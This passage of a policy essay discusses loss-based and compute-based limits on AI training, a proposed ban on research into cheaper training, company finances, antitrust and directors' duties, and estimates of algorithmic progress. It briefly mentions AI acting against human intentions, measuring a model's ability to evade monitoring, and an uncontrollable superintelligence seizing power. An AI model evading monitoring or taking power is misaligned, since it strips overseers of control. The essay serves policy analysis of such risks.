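loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

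Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not cross a limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He also published OpenAI's results, although they help competitors see where the company stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen roughly seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

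A limit on loss applies whether a company improves its model with more chips or with better methods. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee speaking personally called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. The table compares a loss limit with a compute limit, assuming better algorithms cut compute needs threefold a year. Both limits start at the ability a 10^26 FLOP training run can reach in year 0.

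| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit: what a legal run of 10^26 FLOP is worth in year-0 FLOP | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^27 |
| Ability limit: FLOP needed to reach it | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| H100s needed to reach the ability limit in three months | 26,000 | 2,900 | 320 |

If the compute limit stays fixed, legal models keep getting better as training gets cheaper. A fixed limit on ability prevents this, but smaller and smaller clusters can break it. After about five years, 100 H100s would be enough, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would struggle to find a cluster of around that size. An ability limit therefore solves the problem of cheaper training only for developers who comply or whom inspectors can still detect.

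### Why loss is not enough

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea in December but listed three drawbacks. The most basic is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, all OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

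In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already raised a similar problem with laws that assume better AI comes from larger pretraining runs. Companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering.

Kaplan's second concern is that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Even honest companies' figures would be hard to compare, because companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

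The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Pacing could then leave them with a stock of unused methods. Forethought has a similar fear about Plan A.

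Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is supposed to prevent. But a developer has to train a model before testing its finished abilities, whereas a regulator can estimate a run's FLOP from the plans. Loss falls in between, because researchers can forecast it fairly well, but not which abilities will appear at a given loss.

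### Preparing defenses during the lead

Controlling the largest developers is useful mainly if they reach dangerous abilities first, and Pilz and colleagues argue that they usually will because they spend the most. A government that watches a few large companies should therefore see most dangerous abilities early. It could require those companies to test their models for such abilities and share what they find. Everyone else would then have time to prepare before the abilities became cheap.

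How long the lead lasts depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose a smaller developer can spend a hundredth as much as the leader. If each year algorithms improve threefold and chips give 49% more performance per dollar, the smaller developer will be able to afford the leader's model in about three years. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year instead, it will take about one year. Both figures assume that the smaller developer learns the new methods immediately and keeps the same budget. Theft or public release of the weights could end the lead immediately, so this argument depends on controlling models as well as chips.

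This argument is in some tension with pacing. A legal limit on ability would help smaller developers catch up, just as a natural limit on performance does. If it bound only the leading companies, their rivals would reach it as training got cheaper, and a rival outside the agreement could pass it. The leaders would have more time to study their models, but a smaller advantage to use in defending people against later models.

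### What to do when the clusters shrink

Supporters of chip controls largely accept that cheaper training weakens the controls. Sastry and colleagues write that AI development becomes "somewhat less governable" each year, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. But they expect the most capable models to still need huge clusters as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Chip controls would then still limit access to the newest abilities, even after they stopped limiting access to older ones.

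Governments could also lower the thresholds as costs fall. The 2023 US executive order on AI set different thresholds for different risks. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But lower thresholds would cover more people. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt consumer hardware and small clusters, because monitoring them would threaten privacy and give governments too much power. If dangerous training ever becomes possible on that hardware, the exemption would prevent governments from monitoring it.

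Controls on running models would help for longer. Many of the most worrying uses of AI would take thousands of chips, as serving a popular model already does. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, starting a runaway cycle of improvement. Someone who had trained such a model cheaply would still need the chips to run all those copies, and cloud companies could refuse to rent them or shut the job down. These controls wouldn't prevent misuse that takes only one copy and a few answers, such as getting help to design a pathogen.

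For those cases, the remaining option is defense. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the compute governments can control be used to protect people from whatever is outside their control. Where attackers have the advantage, Pilz and colleagues want governments to act early and perhaps intervene to stop a particularly dangerous ability from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day check code on site without revealing its secrets, which would help if AI development came to need fewer chips.

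Defense would not be enough if an uncontrollable superintelligence were fatal wherever it appeared. A lead would then help only if someone used it to learn how to build a safe one or to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Plan A relies on doing one of these by about 2040. Scher and colleagues would also restrict new training methods, because each one brings that deadline closer and they don't want to depend on meeting it.

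## The case for letting companies keep cutting training costs

Some people oppose a research ban because they think cheaper training does more good than harm. Others accept that it may be dangerous but think companies will pursue it whatever researchers say. These arguments need separate answers, because companies might keep cutting training costs even if someone proved it harmful, and their refusal to stop wouldn't show that they should continue.

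### Who gains from cheaper training

Universities and small companies can't afford to train frontier models. In *Green AI*, a 2019 paper, Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge and colleagues asked researchers to judge new methods by efficiency as well as accuracy, and to publish what each model cost to develop, train and run. They hoped to reduce AI's energy use and to let "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" write high-quality papers. Yudkowsky and Soares fear much the same development, because training that is cheap enough for students is also cheap enough for people whom no inspector will ever visit.

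Safety researchers would benefit too. To find out whether a change in training makes a model more honest, they need to train models with and without it and compare them. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour, so ten versions would cost $110 million. A method that needed a tenth of the compute would reduce that to $11 million, which a national research program could afford.

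MIRI's draft agreement would leave some room for such work. At the same compute price, the largest run that needs no approval would cost about $11,000, and the largest legal run about $1.1 million. People could also still study existing models. But researchers could use only approved training methods, so they could train more capable models on the same budget only as chips got cheaper.

Better training methods also save electricity, since halving the compute halves the electricity used. Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 5.6 million chip-hours in a 10^25 FLOP run use about 7 gigawatt-hours before cooling, roughly what 650 American homes use in a year. But the largest developers tend to use such savings for bigger runs, so the savings on any given model are a poor argument that the industry as a whole will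 use less electricity.

Customers gain when more companies can offer a good model, because competition gives each company more reason to lower its prices. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to discounts and lower prices on new models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to follow.

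### Whether it would spread power

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in a 2024 open letter that companies should release their models openly, partly so that power over AI would not end up with a few firms. Releasing weights openly differs from making training cheap, but both let more people have a capable model of their own. A year later, though, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released.

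In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policies that try to keep AI in a few trusted hands would make society more fragile. If everyone depends on the same few models, a flaw in one can cause trouble everywhere at once. They prefer letting AI spread and strengthening society's defenses.

Supporters of a ban reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than today's training costs do. Whoever first had a superintelligence they could control might outdo every rival in science, business and war, and use that lead to stop others from catching up. If nobody could control it, the AI itself would hold the power. Scher and colleagues add that AI short of superintelligence could also help a few people gain extreme power through surveillance, propaganda and police repression. They concede that the agreement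 they propose creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but consider these less dangerous than the present course.

The earlier example, in which every level of ability gets ten times cheaper every two years, supports their reply. Suppose level E, which costs $10 billion in year 0, is superintelligence. The company with $1 billion can train it in year 2, the firm with $10 million in year 6 and the university group with $100,000 in year 10. Cheaper training lets everyone reach superintelligence sooner, but the richest company still gets there first, and its four-year lead over the next firm might be far longer than it needs to make that lead permanent.

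This argument won't persuade people who think superintelligence is remote. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. On that view, a ban gives up competition now to prevent something that may never happen. The dispute over power therefore depends largely on the dispute over superintelligence.

A ban could also concentrate power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries that international restraint tends to centralize AI development and could let authoritarian governments gain ground. Carlsmith still favors making restraint possible, and criticizes opponents who admit that survival might require it, writing that their plan for that case amounts to dying.

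Under the draft agreement, companies could keep using the frontier models they had already trained. Newcomers could not legally train anything comparable, and the ban on research would stop them from finding ways to make a comparable model small enough to be legal. The agreement would therefore protect today's leaders from new competitors. Governments could reduce the harm by regulating prices or forcing the leaders to license their models, but people who dislike the power of large AI companies have good reason to ask how a ban would affect competition before supporting one.

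### What companies spend on compute

The other argument starts with how much AI companies spend, and doesn't depend on whether cheaper training is good. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58% of revenue, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Spending about 6% less on compute and infrastructure would have eliminated the loss.

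Other large developers also spend heavily, though their accounts are hard to compare:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating result | Compute or capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion loss | Nearly half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier |
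| Alphabet | 2025 | $403 billion | $129 billion profit | $91 billion of capital spending |
| Meta | 2025 | $201 billion | $83 billion profit | $72 billion of capital spending |

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts that OpenAI's figures come from audited accounts that reached the press. Alphabet's and Meta's figures come from their annual results, and their capital spending also supports search, advertising and other businesses.

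None of these figures covers training alone. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the text its models process, and serving those customers takes a lot of chips. A taboo on cheaper training would still let the company cut some of its running costs. Article VIII would restrict the company more, because the article also covers efficiency in use.

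Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. 吕 reports that about $448 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, including about $70 billion between October 2026 and September 2027. That first year's payments are roughly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. About $214 billion of the commitments is not firm, because it depends on conditions such as partners finding finance or comes with a right to cancel.

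The company is in no danger of running out of money soon. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September. It could ignore a cheaper method for a while, but its competitors would gain an advantage every month it did.

### What investors reward

"Companies answerable to shareholders" usually means publicly traded companies, and more AI developers are publicly traded now than a year ago. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public for many years, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok, went public in June. Anthropic followed on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

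OpenAI is still private, but it has to satisfy the people who fund it. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be a bad moment to go public "given everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December the company expected to list its shares in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise money privately, but had lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

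Investors seem to care about costs. According to 吕, they have started to ask whether AI companies' profits can last and whether their compute commitments will pay off. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, expected a listing to make Anthropic choose between developing new abilities, perhaps at a loss, and delivering financial results. Forrester also noted that some business customers had already cut back on using Claude because it cost too much.

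It's harder to show that investors reward cheaper training in particular. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, but buyers may have been paying for its growth, its models or its popularity. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. Nolan attributes the fall largely to expensive short-term contracts for compute. Better training methods could improve the margin for investors, but so could cheaper contracts, higher prices or answering queries more efficiently.

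### What happens to a company that stops alone

Competitors put more direct pressure on a company than shareholders do. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. A company that froze its methods would need three times its rivals' compute to match their models after one year and nine times after two. By then, it would have to pay $900 million to match a rival's $100 million training run.

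The table gives an invented example of how this affects two equal rivals. Each number is the annual profit, in billions of dollars, of the company choosing between the two rows.

| | Rival keeps cutting costs | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps cutting costs | 2 | 6 |
| Company stops | −3 | 2 |

Whatever its rival does, the company makes more money by continuing to cut training costs. But if both continue, competition forces them to spend the savings on lower prices or larger training runs, so each earns $2 billion, the same as if both stop. This example may understate the profit from continuing, since better and cheaper models also attract new customers. Still, a company with a strong reason not to stop alone can have only a weak reason to oppose a rule that makes everyone stop.

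Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization but has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds similar reasoning in the company's stock market filing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators in without waiting for other companies to do the same, but it wants other measures that slow development to apply across the industry. Its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't build such AI.

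Chinese competition makes the problem harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points to Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business went on to commit billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser also warns that long-lasting export controls can push countries such as China to make their chips more efficient.

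Research is easier to move than buildings, so a company might respond to a national ban by keeping its headquarters in California and moving its algorithm team to a country without one. The ban would still have some effect, because moving senior researchers would take time and some would refuse to go, but it would mostly hurt the companies that stayed.

### What happened when the leaders agreed to slow down

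In September 2026 company leaders supported slower AI development, which the objection would not have predicted. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development, even at a cost.

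Their firm commitments were much smaller. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Giving evaluators this access doesn't stop a company from looking for cheaper training methods. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated effort.

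Slower development could even give companies more reason to look for cheaper training methods. If an agreement limited how capable models could be, a company couldn't win customers with a more powerful model, but it could still try to build a permitted one for less. Training costs would then become one of the main things companies compete on, unless the agreement also covered research into cheaper training.

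An agreement to stop research that cuts training costs could also violate competition law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety without breaking antitrust rules. European companies can't request a similar waiver because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The EU treaty's ban on cartels specifically mentions agreements to limit technical development.

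Carmakers have faced antitrust cases over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American manufacturers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI companies could argue that an agreement to hold back research on cheaper training protects the public, while the carmakers' agreements harmed it, but they would want a government to accept that argument before they signed anything. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which is true of steps it takes alone.

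### What the law asks of directors

American courts give directors much more freedom than the objection often assumes when it claims that they have a legal duty to cut costs. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors made a decision on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a shareholder who sues can overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake or didn't inform themselves, the judge won't ask whether a different decision would have made more money.

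A board could turn down a cheaper training method because it feared accidents, lawsuits, stricter regulation or the loss of worried staff. Companies often make similar choices when they decline profitable products that might damage their reputation.

In a 2010 case about the classified-ads site Craigslist, a Delaware judge ruled that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims at something other than the company's value to stockholders. A board that chose not to cut training costs would therefore need to connect that restraint to the company's own interests. Human extinction would be bad for stockholders, but a director might struggle to show that one company's restraint would do much to prevent it.

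Another limit is that a careful AI company with a conventional structure could be sold to a less careful owner. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum.

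Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided part of this problem by becoming public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

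This structure allows the company to show restraint but doesn't force it to. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over how directors strike the balance, so people who fear superintelligence but own no stock can't. Stockholders of a listed company need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth to sue. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the real test comes when the public benefit gets expensive. The listed companies with this structure have so far been much smaller, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because of the structure, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

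A legal ban would change the duties of every board, whatever its structure. Directors may not knowingly break the law to make money, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect them if they do. In a 2011 case about the safety record of the coal company Massey Energy, a judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A shareholder could not win a lawsuit against a board for obeying a ban on research. The board might have a duty to shareholders to try to change the law, but not to break it by doing the research in secret.

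### When cheaper training is bad for business

A company gains most from a cheaper training method when its rivals don't know it. It can then train a better model than they can or charge less for the same one. Once everyone knows the method, competition removes most of that advantage, and new companies can enter the market. The largest developers therefore have a commercial reason to support the part of a taboo that discourages publication, and they already keep most of their methods secret.

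Anthropic, for example, had evidently kept some of its efficiency secret before its disclosure in December 2026. Such secrecy slows the spread of cheap training without slowing the research. It also makes a ban harder to enforce, because a company that already publishes nothing won't attract attention by staying silent once the research is forbidden.

A developer trying to catch up has less of a lead to lose, so it may publish its models and methods to attract researchers, customers and outside programmers, as DeepSeek has done. Methods also spread when employees change jobs, particularly in California, where the law generally doesn't let a company stop its staff from joining a rival. Companies still guard methods they expect to leak, because a few months' lead can be worth billions of dollars.

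Cheaper training methods rarely reduce what the largest developers spend on training. Amodei explained in January 2025, when DeepSeek's low costs were in the news, that smarter systems are so valuable that companies put all the savings into training them. A ban would therefore mostly slow these companies' progress rather than raise their spending. That would hurt them less if their rivals also slowed down and much more if they didn't.

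Companies that sell chips worry that cheaper training will reduce demand for their products. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour came to $5.6 million. The figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and over the following weekend its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of any American company up to then.

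Many investors had concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, but the fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence that cheap training hurts chip sellers. The cost figure had been public for a month, and investors were also reacting to the arrival of a strong Chinese competitor. The shares rose nearly 9% the next day, recovering about half of the loss, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Demand for chips had kept growing because developers used better methods to attempt more. A chip company might fear a method that let people train dangerous models on home computers, but the DeepSeek episode gives it little reason to fund a campaign against ordinary efficiency gains.

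The richest developers may have more to gain from restrictions than smaller firms. If a new method lets a small firm match their models within a year or two, their huge clusters protect them less from competition. A rule that froze training methods would keep newcomers out. Some companies might support such a rule for bad reasons, and governments would have to make sure it restrained the leaders' research as well as their competitors'.

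### Which kinds of restraint survive the objection

How much the objection matters depends on who else has to stop:

| Kind of restraint | What a company faces if it complies | Does the objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| One company's promise | Rivals everywhere overtake it | Yes, for any company that needs to stay at the frontier |
| A voluntary agreement among leaders | Members can cheat, outsiders continue, and antitrust law may forbid the deal | Mostly |
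| A law in one country | Domestic rivals stop, but foreign ones continue | Partly, because it may buy some months |
| A rule that binds and punishes all serious rivals | Nobody gains by continuing legally | No, if enforcement works |

The objection is strongest against a request that companies stop, so a taboo among researchers would need another way to influence their employers. A board could lawfully agree to the request, but its company would lose ground to every competitor that refused. A company with a lead could hold back for a short time. OpenAI paused some training for a few weeks in 2026 after safety incidents and remained among the leaders. Giving up cheaper methods for good is a much larger sacrifice, and it grows every year.

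A rule with penalties changes the calculation. Suppose a company gains *g* by secretly using a forbidden method, has a probability *p* of getting caught and then pays a penalty *F*. Breaking the rule stops being profitable, on average, when:

p × F > g

If the method is worth $2 billion and the chance of getting caught is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion. Governments could make it that large by taking away a company's chips or its right to sell models. They could also threaten executives with prison, a penalty that would fall on them personally and not on shareholders. In the example of the two rivals, with an expected penalty of $6 billion, a company that continued would lose $4 billion if its rival also continued and break even if its rival stopped, so stopping would be the better choice in both cases.

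The calculation fails if inspectors have almost no chance of detecting the research, or if a foreign government protects the company doing it. Both are serious problems for a ban, but they concern enforcement and diplomacy, not a supposed duty to shareholders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical response to Amodei, Karpf (2026) makes the general point that regulation shapes what markets reward. Companies have been racing in a market where nothing penalizes racing.

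Their interests still affect whether governments ever pass such a rule. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. Altman has also said he would welcome federal safety standards. Supporting such laws does not mean supporting a ban on research into better training. 吕 reports that Anthropic has told investors AI may soon be speeding up AI progress so much that one year brings what took two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic presents this as a risk, because safety work might not keep up, but its business plan also depends on that speedup.

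## How fast training costs fall, and what drives the fall

Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. The range is wide because researchers have measured different things over different periods. Governments have several years to decide whether to restrict research if the rate is threefold, but may have only one if it is sixtyfold.

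### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. MIRI calls it the canonical paper on the subject. The team collected the scores of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

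That estimate covers only pretraining, in a period that ended before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so it leaves out what later models gained from reinforcement learning.

A newer estimate uses tests of what finished models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to solve a practical problem first. Most tests become too easy within months or a few years, so an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. The team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and fitted them to one formula:

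score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α describes how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even models that have no test in common.

On that scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The team estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which they describe as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The formula assumes that a single number can sum up a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding test than the formula predicted and worse on one that used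 images.

The highest figures are for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, measured it in December 2025 for models from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and ability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of ability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall at that level.

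The median slope was a 16-fold fall a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold, which means that compute needs halve every two months. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Catch-up progress is the kind of progress most relevant to a research ban, because the fear is that many more people will be able to build what only a few can build now. It is also the hardest kind to measure well.

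### Whether a few wasteful models explain the highest figure

One critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, skewed Scher's analysis. Their developers were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would let a later developer match them with far less compute just by being competent. The critic suggested separate figures for catching up with models like these and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

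When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models did not drive the results, though a drop of about a quarter in the average still seemed large for removing only two models. The median is therefore the safer number to use, since removing them did not change it.

Another of the critic's complaints still stands. Scher's method gave a fall of only 1.2-fold a year at some levels of ability and more than 19,000-fold a year at others. Such a wide range suggests that the trend lines depend heavily on which few models lie on them.

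The method may also be biased, in either direction. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so later models can look better than they are. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use, so comparing training compute alone overstates the savings. On the other hand, Scher had to leave out many models whose developers keep their compute secret, and the critic thought such gaps would usually make progress look slower than it was.

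The critic's forecast was close to Scher's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The critic predicted that a year later someone would match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold saving, with an 80% range of roughly 4-fold to 60-fold. Both thought threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

### Savings that depend on the size of the run

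Many new methods save a different share of compute depending on the size of the training run, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. A scale-dependent innovation saves little in small runs and much more in large ones, so its measured gain depends on the size of the run.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Based on other papers, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold gain.

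They found most of the missing gain by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. By extending that trend to the largest runs, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. For small models, progress had been far slower than the headline rate.

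In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses a thought experiment to show why this makes the usual estimates misleading. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and nobody invented anything in between. The usual method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

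Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. One of the larger improvements, "mixture of experts", passes each piece of text through only part of the network, which cuts computation by perhaps a factor of two or three. Five other well-known refinements together cut it by less than a factor of 1.5. The estimate excludes gains from better data, which Byrnes thinks matter a lot.

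As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough breakdown of that factor is:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Running the hardware more efficiently | 2.5 |
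| Better training data | 8 |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they cut it 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This estimate comes from one comparison between two small models, and Byrnes claims no expertise in training them. But it fits the finding that small runs have gained less than large ones.

Company insiders report faster progress. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better methods were cutting training costs about fourfold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in a 2020 paper by his team. Byrnes finds this hard to believe as a long-run rate, since seven years at fourfold would make a 16,000-fold saving, and suspects that it counts some gains twice. For example, when a company adds chips, they may spend more time waiting for each other, so that useful work falls from 60% of full speed to 40%. Getting it back to 60% is difficult, but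 an estimate that already counts the new chips at 60% would count the same gain twice if it added a 1.5-fold saving for that work.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small in the figures that companies themselves use. Davidson is interested in whether AI that improves algorithms could set off a runaway cycle without any new chips. In many models of such a cycle, the answer depends on this ratio:

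r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is high enough, each improvement leads to a bigger one. Methods whose gains depend on scale can make *r* look too high, because past gains came while training runs were growing. In a cycle without new chips, the runs would hardly grow.

Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model, using newer methods, with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports that the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with the new methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the reduction is a factor of 2.5.

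The gap is modest because the run grew only threefold between the two models, and Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. The two findings are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues examined eleven years in which training runs grew many thousandfold, so a much larger part of the gain they measured could come from scale.

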